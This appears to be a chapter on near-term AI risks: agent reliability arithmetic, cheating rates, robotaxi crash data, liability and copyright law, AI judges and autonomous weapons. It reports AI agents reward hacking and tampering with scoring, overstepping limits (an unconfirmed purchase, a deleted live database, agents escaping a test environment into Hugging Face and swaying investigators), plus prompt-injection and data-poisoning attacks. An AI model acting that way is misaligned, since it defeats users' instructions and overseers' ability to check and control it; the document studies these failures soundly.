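A bug in a program that can spend money, edit files or drive a car does more harm than a bug in a chess program, which only loses a game, and the harm often happens before anyone has checked the program's work. Russell and colleagues sorted such failures into failures of verification, validity, security and control. All four kinds have already happened in systems that are far from matching people at every skill.

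### Four ways to fail

A system fails verification when it doesn't do what its designers specified. In 2025, Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses a web browser, made a purchase without the user's confirmation, which its designers had intended as a safeguard. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists Operator with other agents that seemed capable in internal tests and then failed in use.

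Engineers can sometimes rule out failures like this by proof. They have proved that seL4, the core of an operating system, meets its formal specification, which gives a strong guarantee against crashes. Nobody knows how to write such a proof for a model with billions of learned numbers that is browsing the open web, so developers rely on tests, which give much weaker guarantees. If an agent makes no mistakes in N independent attempts, and N is large, the developer can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/N. At that confidence level, showing that an agent is 99.9% reliable takes about 3,000 flawless attempts, and five flawless attempts show only that it succeeds at least 55% of the time.

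The robot vacuum cleaner that met its specification by dumping its dirt was a hypothetical failure of validity. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes real ones, in which models from several developers got impossibly high scores by exploiting bugs in the scoring code or tampering with the set-up. The models disavowed such tricks when METR asked about them, so they had not misunderstood the task. In a more everyday example from freelance work, IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* describes how an agent might use an image generator to fake a 3D rendering, which a client who only glanced at the picture might accept. A proof can't prevent this, because the specification is the only formal statement of what people want, so there is nothing to check the specification against.

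Attackers can cause AI agents to fail. In spring 2025, nearly 2,000 people took part in a month-long contest to make 22 AI models break their own rules. Gray Swan (2025), the security company that ran it, counted 1.8 million attempts and 62,000 successes, or about one in 29. The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test* shows one attack that got an agent to disclose another patient's medical record. Hiding instructions in a website, PDF or email for the agent to read worked 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for direct requests.

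The contest used staged scenarios, so it measured how vulnerable the systems were, not how much harm attacks caused. But real attackers can try again, and an attack that works 20% of the time has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent tries. Newer models vary widely in how well they resist attacks. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that in Gray Swan's latest tests, attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon within 15 tries only 2.3% of the time, compared with 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

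A control failure means that people cannot correct a system in time. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had escaped from one of its test environments and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. For two months nobody realised what the agents were doing, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, so nobody had a reason to stop them. Checking afterwards was also difficult, because the outside investigators used AI to analyse the agents' behaviour, and METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, said the agents' reasoning often swayed that AI. The break-in was also a validity failure, because the agents were trying to do well on an evaluation in a way that nobody had intended.

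### Why ability grows faster than reliability

Two agents can have the same average score and be very different to work with. Suppose a steady agent and an erratic agent each handle 80% of a shop's refund requests correctly. The steady one fails on every request in foreign currency and no others, so the shop sends those to a person. The erratic one can fail on any kind of request, so someone has to check them all.

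Rabanser and colleagues measure this difference by having an agent attempt each task several times. Outcome consistency is the average, over all tasks, of

(2p − 1)²

where p is the share of attempts at a task that succeed. For the steady agent p is always 1 or 0, so it scores 1. If the erratic agent succeeds 80% of the time on every task, it scores 0.36. An agent that succeeds half the time on every task scores zero.

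The researchers tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve searching the web and working with files. τ-bench simulates customer service, and the researchers used the 26 airline tasks whose answers others had verified. Each model attempted every task five times. They also reworded the instructions, made some tools fail on purpose, and asked each model how confident it was in its work.

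Accuracy rose a great deal over those two years, but reliability rose only slightly. Reliability improved moderately on customer service and hardly at all on GAIA. Models usually coped when a tool broke, but many did worse when the same request was reworded, for example from "cancel my subscription" to "end my plan". Newer models were better at estimating their overall chance of success, but not consistently better at identifying which of their answers were wrong, which is what a supervisor with limited time most needs to know.

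The formula suggests one reason. When a model goes from never completing a task to completing it 60% of the time, its accuracy on that task rises by 60 percentage points, but its consistency falls from 1 to 0.04. A model learning many new tasks at once will have many in this half-learned state. Rabanser and colleagues suggest another reason, that larger models know more ways to solve a problem and so vary more between attempts. They found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, though a weak model can also get a high consistency score by failing every time.

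The qualities that did improve, such as giving realistic confidence estimates and obeying rules, are probably ones that developers trained for. So the slow progress on consistency may reflect what developers have worked on more than any limit of the technology. The evidence also comes from only two benchmarks, with one set-up for each. But OpenAI's figures for its own researchers' tasks also suggest that consistency is improving slowly, since the 80% time horizon estimated from them barely moved while the 50% horizon more than doubled.

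Even a consistency score doesn't measure how much damage a failure does. In 2025 an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database despite instructions not to. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a disaster 1% of the time would still have an excellent average. By comparison, the American aviation regulator's target is one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours.

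How reliable an agent must be also depends on who checks its work before it takes effect. A programmer can benefit from an assistant that is right 90% of the time by checking its work and rejecting the mistakes, but a customer-service agent with the same accuracy, working alone, gives one customer in ten the wrong answer.

### The arithmetic of long tasks

Most real work takes many steps. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and its errors are independent of one another, its chance of completing N steps without an error is

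pᴺ

An agent that is right 99% of the time at each step completes 100 steps without error only about 37% of the time, because 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37. To complete the same 100 steps without error 90% of the time, it must be right about 99.9% of the time at each step, because 0.9^(1/100) ≈ 0.999. It would have to cut its errors from one step in 100 to about one in 950.

| Right at each step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
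|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

An agent that makes errors a tenth as often can do tasks ten times as long with the same chance of success. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) uses compounding errors to explain why agents that are reliable on short tasks almost always fail on long ones. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) also finds, across many studies, that agents carry out most steps correctly and still fail the whole task.

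But that calculation gives the chance of a run with no errors, and an employer only needs the final result to be right. People make small mistakes all day and fix most of them. If the agent makes as many mistakes as before but repairs nine out of ten before they matter, its effective error rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, and its chance of getting 100 steps right rises from 37% to 90%. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) models the process with separate rates for making an error, recovering from it, and letting it turn into failure, and concludes that long-run success depends mainly on recovery.

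AI agents are still bad at recovering from their own mistakes. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) examined what happens after an agent's first mistake. In 69.5% of those runs the agent never solved the task, and in 38.5% its reasoning never mentioned the error. On software tasks, agents got 3.0% of steps wrong after a correct step and 40.4% after a wrong one.

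The simple sum also misleads because errors come in clusters. Those last two figures together imply that about 4.8% of all steps are wrong, and at that average rate a 50-step run would be free of errors about 9% of the time. But an agent that hasn't yet made a mistake faces only the 3% rate, so its chance of an error-free run is 0.97⁵⁰, or 22%. Clustering leaves more runs without errors and makes the rest much worse. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research, similarly concludes that long runs tend to go well or go badly off course, and that nobody can yet reliably predict which. Some of the clustering may come from hard tasks, which produce many errors whether or not one leads to the next.

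The philosopher Toby Ord applied the constant-error idea to METR's time horizons in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). If an agent is equally likely to fail in every minute's worth of human work, its 50% horizon is a half-life, and its 80% horizon should be about a third as long (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32). By this rule, Claude Opus 4.5's 80% horizon should have been about 93 minutes, but METR estimated 27 minutes.

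Ord has since concluded that agents' failure rates fall as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) replies that horizon data can't show this, because a mix of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve even if the failure rate on each task stays constant. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are easy, with a 0.1% chance of failure at each step, and half are hard, with a 5% chance. After 100 steps 46% of the runs are still on track, and after 200 steps 41% are. The overall failure rate falls because nearly all the hard tasks fail early, leaving mostly easy ones. Running the same tasks repeatedly can distinguish the two explanations. The answer matters for deciding whether an agent that has worked well for an hour needs less watching in the next one.

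### How often models cheat

These calculations all assume that an agent is trying to do the task. Sometimes it pursues a high score instead, which researchers call cheating or reward hacking. In early December 2026, Gray Swan published cheating rates across 25 test scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8% of runs, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1%. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, at 62.8%, and xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9%.

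TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's explanation that a model rewarded in training for passing a check can learn to pass it without doing the task. Gray Swan says the target cheating rate should be very close to zero, because agents have many opportunities to cheat each day. An agent that cheats 0.8% of the time would have a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 opportunities. At a rate of 4.1%, the chance is over 98%. Ordinary work probably offers fewer loopholes than scenarios designed to contain them, so these figures are better for comparing models than for predicting how often they will cheat in an office.

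CheatBench, a test published in October by the non-profit Center for AI Safety, gave different rates. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated least, at 11%, followed by Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 at 39%, while Grok cheated 78% of the time. Grok did badly on both tests, but OpenAI's models took the top four places in Gray Swan's ranking and neither of the top two in CheatBench. This may be partly because GPT-6.2 Astra is newer. The differences are large enough that a buyer shouldn't rely on one test.

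The British government's AI Security Institute found in July that every model it tested cheated at least sometimes on its cybersecurity evaluations, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. CyberScoop reports that the institute found no relationship between how capable a model was and how often it cheated, and that its researchers suspect that training methods are the cause. Gray Swan's results fit that explanation, since models from the same company tend to get similar scores. They also suggest that developers can reduce cheating if they try.

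Cheating can go unnoticed when agents are also making real progress. The best agents now do passable work on about a fifth of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, up from 2.5% a year earlier. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on both tests, told IT Brew that the team first noticed agents taking shortcuts on those projects.

### Are driverless taxis safer than people?

Narrow automation can also be more reliable than the people it replaces. Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company, runs driverless taxis in several American cities and compares its published crash rates with those of human drivers in the same areas. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, made its own comparison in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

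| | Waymo's figures | IIHS's figures |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 271 million, to June 2026 | About 50 million, 2021–2024 |
| What counts | Crashes with any reported injury | Crashes a reasonable person would report to the police |
| Waymo's crashes per million miles | 0.67 | 1.28 |
| Human drivers' crashes per million miles | 3.77 | 4.06 |
| Difference | 82% fewer | 68% fewer |

Waymo also reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers. Its cars drive 99.99993% of miles without an injury crash, compared with 99.9996% for human drivers. The human rate shows how reliable a machine must be before it can replace people at a job they do well.

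Critics dispute what these figures compare. The human average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, and many old cars. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) cites critics who think the gap mainly shows how well automatic emergency braking works. Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, says safety dashboards can serve as publicity that plays down unusual cases and traffic jams. Jacobs notes in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* that half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with low speed limits, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Neither comparison covers freeways or snow.

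Some of these objections address a different question. A city deciding whether to let robotaxis replace ordinary traffic should compare them with ordinary drivers, including drunk ones. Finding out whether the software drives better than an alert person in a new car requires another comparison, and Waymo says the public mileage data for that doesn't exist.

The method of counting affects the result, but probably not enough to reverse it. Waymo adjusts its estimate of the human injury rate upward because drivers don't report about 32% of injury crashes to the police. Without that correction, the reduction would still be about 74%. The results are less certain for individual cities. IIHS found 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco, and 4% more in Austin, where Waymo had driven few miles. Deaths are too rare for a firm comparison. About 40,000 people die on American roads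 for every 3.2 trillion miles driven, and at that rate there would be only three or four deaths over Waymo's whole distance.

Waymo's cars probably do well partly because they drive only in areas the company has mapped, and Waymo decides when they are ready for a new one. Crashes also have serious consequences for the company responsible. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, recall that a single pedestrian's death in 2018 helped end Uber's driverless programme, and that Cruise's ended after one of its cars dragged a woman whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. Partly automated cars have a different weakness. They drive themselves while a person watches the road, but supervising is monotonous and many drivers come to trust the system too much.

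### Why incident counts mislead

Waymo reported 797 crashes to the American government in six months, but the federal definition of a crash has included any physical contact with a vehicle, person or object. In 41% of Waymo's reported crashes, the collision changed the vehicle's speed by less than one mile an hour. Human drivers rarely report such bumps, so the total can't be compared directly with the number of crashes they report.

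Teoh and colleagues show how much cleaning such data needs. They began with 1,692 reports about driverless vehicles from several companies and removed duplicates, which left 977 incidents. They then excluded incidents that weren't crashes, weren't on public roads, or happened while a person was driving, along with two that had incomplete descriptions, which left 736. They judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22% of those to the police. This judgement was subjective, though for each case either at least two of the three researchers agreed or all three discussed it. Only Waymo publishes how far its cars drive without anyone at the wheel, so the researchers couldn't calculate a crash rate for any other company.

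Records for other kinds of AI are much worse. In May 2026 METR documented 44 incidents in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* explains that 18 of these were selected from the cheating METR found in its own tests. None of the agents effectively disabled its monitors or erased its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every case. The list shows what kinds of misbehaviour occur, but not how often, because METR doesn't know how many millions of runs went well or how many bad ones went unnoticed.

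Public collections such as the AI Incident Database rely largely on press reports, so they tend to catch failures in famous products and miss those that happen inside companies. The number of incidents in any such collection is roughly

uses × failure rate × share reported

Suppose that in one year people give AI agents four times as many tasks, the agents fail half as often per task, and the share of failures that become public rises from 10% to 20%. The number of publicly known failures would quadruple even though the agents had become twice as reliable. It could also fall while the agents got worse, if companies stopped disclosing failures.

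Companies mostly decide for themselves whether to report AI incidents. Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic congressman from Virginia, told The Indian Express that he believed the Hugging Face break-in was unprecedented but couldn't be sure, because reporting is voluntary. He wants to make it compulsory. METR wants companies to log every incident systematically and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. Until companies do this, publishing failures will make a company look less safe than companies that don't.

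## What legal problems does AI already raise?

Voluntary incident reports can show how AI systems fail, but judges and legislators have to decide who bears the loss. They also have to decide whether companies may train AI on other people's work, and how far AI may take part in judging court cases. The cases so far have involved systems such as an airline's chatbot and a search tool for lawyers, neither of which comes close to matching people at every skill.

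### Who pays for harm?

In November 2022, after Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that passengers could claim the discount within 90 days of buying a ticket. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets, applied for the discount, and then learned that the airline didn't give it for trips already taken.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case in British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Moffatt won damages over a wrong statement by the airline's chatbot. The claim succeeded under the law of negligence, which makes people pay for harm they cause through carelessness. Moffatt had to prove that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was wrong and carelessly made, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for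 information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and awarded C$650.88. Air Canada never explained how the chatbot worked, but the tribunal could decide the case without that information.

Under strict product liability, a company can be liable for harm from a defective product even if it wasn't careless. The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) explains that the claimant must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) extends this kind of liability to software, including AI, that companies put on the market from 9 December 2026.

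Moffatt's claim would fail under the directive. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and a wrong answer about refunds endangers nobody. The directive also compensates people only for death, injury, damaged property and lost personal data, along with the losses that follow from them, so it wouldn't cover the cost of an overpriced ticket.

Suppose instead that a pharmacy's chatbot tells customers that two medicines are safe together, and ten of them end up in hospital in one year, at a cost of $20,000 each. In a negligence case, the pharmacy could answer that it had tested the chatbot thoroughly. The American judge Learned Hand suggested in 1947 how to weigh such an answer. Leaving out a precaution is careless if

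B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the chance of an accident without it and L is the size of the loss. Here the expected loss, P × L, is $200,000 a year. If a $50,000 filter would have prevented the errors, the pharmacy was careless not to buy it. If the only remedy was to have pharmacists check every answer for $500,000, the pharmacy wasn't careless and the customers bear the loss themselves. Under strict liability the pharmacy owes $200,000 in either case, provided the customers can show a defect.

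A defect is hard to prove when nobody can explain why a model gave a particular answer, so the directive lets courts order companies to disclose evidence. If a claim is still excessively difficult to prove for technical reasons, but a defect is likely, the court must presume there is one unless the company proves otherwise.

Companies have defences too. The pharmacy could argue that its chatbot gave bad information rather than malfunctioned, since information by itself isn't a product. A company can also escape liability if the science of the time could not have revealed the defect. That exception could matter a lot for AI models, whose failures often surprise their developers. Strict liability helps people with physical injuries, but how much will depend on the first rulings.

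The new rules will also take effect at different times in different countries. Five days before the directive was due to take effect, Ireland had not published a draft of the national law needed to implement it, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Britain's Law Commission proposed similar rules in October and expects to report in late 2027.

If software wrongly refuses someone a loan, the directive doesn't help them, and they usually have to prove fault under national law. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate directive to make such claims about AI easier, but withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament want it back, while Arba Kokalari, of the centre-right, thinks existing rules are enough. Italy has gone ahead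 alone with a decree, in force since 30 September 2026. Mondaq's *Italy’s Evolving AI Framework* reports that it lets courts presume an AI system caused the harm and lets victims claim directly from the system's insurer.

### The American states' lawsuits

American states have relied mainly on laws that predate AI. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 for both negligence and strict liability, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). Florida can still win on negligence if a judge decides that ChatGPT isn't a product.

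On 14 October the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state courts. They allege that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, reinforced delusions and encouraged self-harm and violence, while OpenAI told the public it was safe. OpenAI replied that it has built protections for children and will keep improving them, as Arab News' *Eight US states sue AI giant OpenAI* reports.

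The eight suits are based largely on consumer protection law. A state can generally win such a case by proving that a company misled people about its product, without proving that a chatbot's words caused a particular death. The families who have sued OpenAI for negligence will probably find causation the hardest thing to prove.

According to Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*, the states also want judges to bar OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can show that they are aligned with human values. Courts have never had to supervise such a requirement. Researchers have no accepted test for alignment, so a judge who granted the request would have to decide what counts as proof.

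California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the July break-in at Hugging Face, accusing it of unfair business practices and of creating a public nuisance (a harm to a whole community). IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports the state's claim that OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. California wants $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. If a court counted each loss of control as one violation, each defendant would owe about $200,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. The state also wants OpenAI to change its practices and surrender profits, and these demands probably matter more.

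OpenAI told the Associated Press that the suit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)). Even if that is true, it may not help OpenAI much, because California argues that the break-in was foreseeable, and a careful company should have foreseen a problem that every lab knows about.

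### May companies train AI on others' work?

Training a model involves copying huge numbers of books, articles and images, and copyright law normally requires the owner's permission. American law makes an exception for "fair use". To decide whether copying is fair, judges weigh its purpose, the nature of the original, how much of it the copier took, and the effect on the original's market.

ROSS Intelligence, a start-up, trained a search tool for lawyers on summaries of court cases from Westlaw, the legal database it hoped to compete with. On 29 September 2026 a federal appeals court, the Third Circuit, ruled that this was not fair use. The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026) notes that the court distinguished ROSS's tool from generative AI, which produces new text or images. The ruling therefore doesn't settle whether companies may train chatbots on copyrighted work.

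In June 2025, two federal judges in California ruled on whether training AI on books is fair use. Both ruled for the AI company, but for different reasons. In a case against Anthropic, William Alsup held that training Claude was fair use because the model turned the books into something very different. In a case against Meta, Vince Chhabria held that the writers who sued had presented too little evidence of harm to their sales, but said that copying books for training will often be illegal.

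The judges disagreed about what counts as harm to the market. Alsup thought that objecting to competition from AI was like objecting to competition from schoolchildren who learn to write by reading the authors' books. Chhabria rejected the comparison because one person with a model can produce countless competing books. His argument gets stronger as models improve, but it applies even if they can't match the best novelists, because thousands of cheap, passable romances could take sales from human authors.

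Alsup also held that Anthropic had no right to keep a library of pirated books. The company settled those claims for $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book, and a court gave final approval in July 2026. At its September rate, Anthropic takes in that much in about eight days. The settlement covers how Anthropic obtained the books, and as a private agreement, it doesn't bind other courts. Suits by authors and news publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft were still pending in November.

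### Can AI take part in judging?

AI first caused trouble in court when lawyers trusted what it wrote. In 2023, a Manhattan judge punished two lawyers for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about such invented material. The database listed 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*).

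New cases have fallen this year, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin had logged only 117 in the fourth quarter by late November, a pace of about 200 for the quarter, though some decisions may not have reached the database yet. He mostly credits better AI models for the decline, and doesn't think there are many cases, all things considered.

A fall in reported errors wouldn't prove that filings are becoming more accurate, because some errors are harder to catch than others. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) breaks down 3,609 errors. In 53% the cited case didn't exist, in 26% the filing misdescribed a real case, and in 20% it invented a quotation. Anyone can discover an invented case by looking it up, but spotting a misdescribed one means reading it. If models stop inventing cases but keep misdescribing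 them, reported errors will fall faster than actual errors. Even specialised legal tools that look up real documents gave false information 17% to 33% of the time in a 2025 study cited by UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

AI can also distort evidence without inventing a citation. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) describes a police officer who asked Microsoft's Copilot to turn interviews with a victim's mother into "the most tear-jerking" statement possible, to get the highest sentence. The Court of Appeal said no officer should ever prepare a witness statement in this way.

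Surveys suggest that most American federal judges also use AI in some capacity, according to *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the University of Chicago Law School's account of an April 2026 lecture by the law professor Eric Posner. One appeals judge asked a model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping" under an insurance policy, although the answer didn't decide the case.

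#### Experiments with machine judges

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) tested whether a model could decide a case itself. They gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case that other researchers had already given to 31 American federal judges. The appeal had four versions, which varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent.

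By the letter of the law, precedent should affect the outcome and sympathy shouldn't. GPT-4o followed precedent and ignored sympathy, as law students had done in the earlier experiment, while the professional judges had responded to sympathy and not precedent. Posner and Saran tried various prompts to make the model behave more like a human judge, but none worked.

Later experiments produced the same pattern. Judges deciding which state's law applied to a dispute were inconsistent and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong, while AI models applied the rules consistently and without mistakes. *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) compared three models with laypeople, lawyers and judges in six experiments covering about 50,000 decisions. People balanced the legal rule against what seemed just. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and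 ignored the law when told to do justice.

Newer models may be better at balancing legal rules with discretion. *JusticeAxis* (2026) sorts a model's judgments into those that strike this balance, those that apply rules too rigidly, and those that use discretion without a legal basis.

| Model | Right balance | Too rigid | No legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 93.8% | 5.5% | 0.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.4% | 11.7% | 3.9% |
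| Qwen3.8-27B | 54.7% | 14.8% | 30.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34.4% | 20.3% | 45.3% |

The two weaker models err mostly by improvising, and the two stronger ones by being too strict, as GPT-4o was in the war crimes case. The models were scored on prepared problems with the facts already established, whereas a trial judge has to decide which witness to believe.

Models were also worse at writing judgments than at answering questions about the law, at least in 2025. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested models on the exam for members of Poland's appeal chamber for public contracts. They did well enough on the multiple-choice questions, but none passed the written judgment. When other models marked the exams, their marks often differed from the official examiners'.

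#### Arguments for and against

The best argument for machine judges is that they could give more people access to a legal decision. Most of the people who file invented citations in American courts have no lawyer, often because they can't afford one. A cheap, quick decision may be worth more to them than a better one they can't get. The American Arbitration Association, which settles disputes privately, has already built an AI platform for such decisions, and Posner thinks machine judging may spread in private arbitration before it reaches the courts.

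Another advantage of AI judges is that they treat similar cases alike. The human judges in the war crimes experiment treated defendants with the same legal position differently because one was more likeable. The main dispute is whether that is a fault. Someone who thinks judges should apply rules as written will see bias, but Posner sees some value in it, and asks whether anyone would want law students, who are as rigid as the models, to be judges.

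Language models can also show a form of sympathy. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) found that models had an elevated tendency to regard victims as more moral than other people. The models were modestly fairer than humans, but results varied between models and between runs.

Consistency can also make errors worse. When one judge misreads a rule, other judges still get it right, and an appeal can correct the mistake. If every court uses the same model, a single misreading leads to the wrong result in every case that depends on that rule, and an appeal court that relies on the model may not notice. Attackers would also have a single target. A speaker at Harvard Law School's panel discussion *Can ChatGPT replace judges?* cited work by Google researchers suggesting that planting a false fact in a model's training data could cost as little as $60.

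The hardest objection to answer is that a model can write a convincing explanation that has little to do with how it reached its decision. A judge must explain a decision so that the losing side can challenge it. Posner admits that human judges also give such explanations, but for a case so close that it could go either way, he said, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it." People can question human judges, criticise them and in some places vote them out.

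*AI-Judicial Simulation* (Akdemir, Lim and colleagues, 2026) examines a compromise in which a model helps draft the judgment and a human judge remains responsible for it. This keeps someone accountable, but it works only if the judge checks the draft carefully. People who supervise reliable software tend to stop checking it closely, and a busy judge with a well-written draft would be tempted to do the same.

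### Can rules keep pace?

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, tries to regulate AI before it does harm. Its heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, including those that help decide who gets a job, a school place or a public service, and those that assist courts. Providers of these systems will have to manage risks, keep records and make sure people can oversee them, but an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed these duties.

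| Measure | Applies from | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk software used on its own | 2 December 2027 (originally August 2026) | Yes |
| EU AI Act, AI inside regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 (originally August 2027) | Yes |
| EU product liability for software | 9 December 2026 | Yes, through national laws |
| White House accord | First deadline 31 December 2026 | No |
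| British product liability for software | No date yet | Only a proposal |

The first delay is 16 months, long enough for the time horizon of AI agents to grow five- to sixteenfold at recent rates. The Commission had argued that companies lacked the technical standards they needed to comply, so an earlier date might have caused more confusion than safety.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the companies signed on 29 September 2026, took effect much faster but has no legal force. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The minimum standards for their internal controls aren't due until a month later, so the auditors may start work before they have standards to audit against.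 Because the commitments are voluntary, a company can't be fined for breaking them, though it would face embarrassment.

Some lawyers and politicians think new rules are mostly unnecessary because courts can adapt old ones. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* supports this view. The tribunal relied on a Canadian precedent from 1993, and Sookman (2024), in a commentary on the case, called the decision an "incremental development of the law", which had previously dealt with pre-programmed tools. The states suing OpenAI are also using old consumer laws. Taylor, Friedman and Matelis (2026) point out in *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* that the states didn't wait for federal AI rules.

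Rules written early can also fit badly. The European Commission drafted the AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT, and sorted systems by their intended use. General-purpose models have no single intended use, so legislators had to add separate rules for them before the law passed. The Act may still fit badly. The Commission is looking into OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that hacked other companies, but some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers the companies' internal testing.

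Courts are slow, though, and mostly act after the damage is done. Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, sued ROSS in 2020. ROSS shut down in early 2021, blaming the cost of the lawsuit, and the appeal ruling came more than five years after that. Lawsuits also miss harms that are small for each person. Few people would spend 15 months pursuing C$650, as Moffatt did, so an error that costs a million customers a few dollars each may never reach a judge unless a state sues or customers bring a class action.

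Leaving the problem to the courts is therefore reasonable where the damage is visible, victims can identify who caused it, and money can repair it. It works badly for very large harms, because damages deter a company only up to the amount it can pay. The revised product liability directive lets governments set up compensation schemes for victims of bankrupt companies, preferably without using taxpayers' money. But a catastrophe with losses above $100 billion, the size Saeri and colleagues asked experts about, could exhaust the funds of both the company and the scheme. Only rules that apply before the harm occurs could prevent such a loss, and Europe's strictest ones won't apply for at least another year.

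## How does AI change weapons before human-level AI?

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it. Russell and colleagues list these weapons among near-term problems, which makes sense because such a weapon needs only a few narrow skills. Europe's AI Act doesn't apply to military systems, and no treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons.

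### What an autonomous weapon has to do

A small attack drone has to steer, recognise a target and decide when to strike. Autopilots have steered aircraft for decades, and where jamming blocks satellite navigation, a drone can navigate by comparing its camera's view with a stored map. It recognises targets with an image model that was trained on thousands of labelled pictures and runs on a computer that fits in one hand. The model gives each object a score, such as 0.93 for "tank". The drone can then decide whether to strike using a single rule, such as attacking if the score stays above 0.9 for a second and the object is inside the area the operator marked on the map.

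Some weapons can find targets without recognising images. Harpy, an Israeli drone in service since the 1990s, searches for radar signals and dives at their source.

Recognising a tank is much easier than judging whether it is lawful to attack it. The law of war forbids attacks on soldiers who are surrendering and attacks that would do excessive harm to civilians. A drone specified only to destroy tanks would meet its specification even if it destroyed one whose crew was surrendering. This is a failure of validity, because the specification itself allows an unlawful attack.

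Even accurate recognition can produce many wrong targets where real ones are rare. If an area holds M military and C civilian vehicles, and the software picks out a share r of the military ones and wrongly picks out a share f of the civilian ones, the share of its targets that are military is

rM / (rM + fC)

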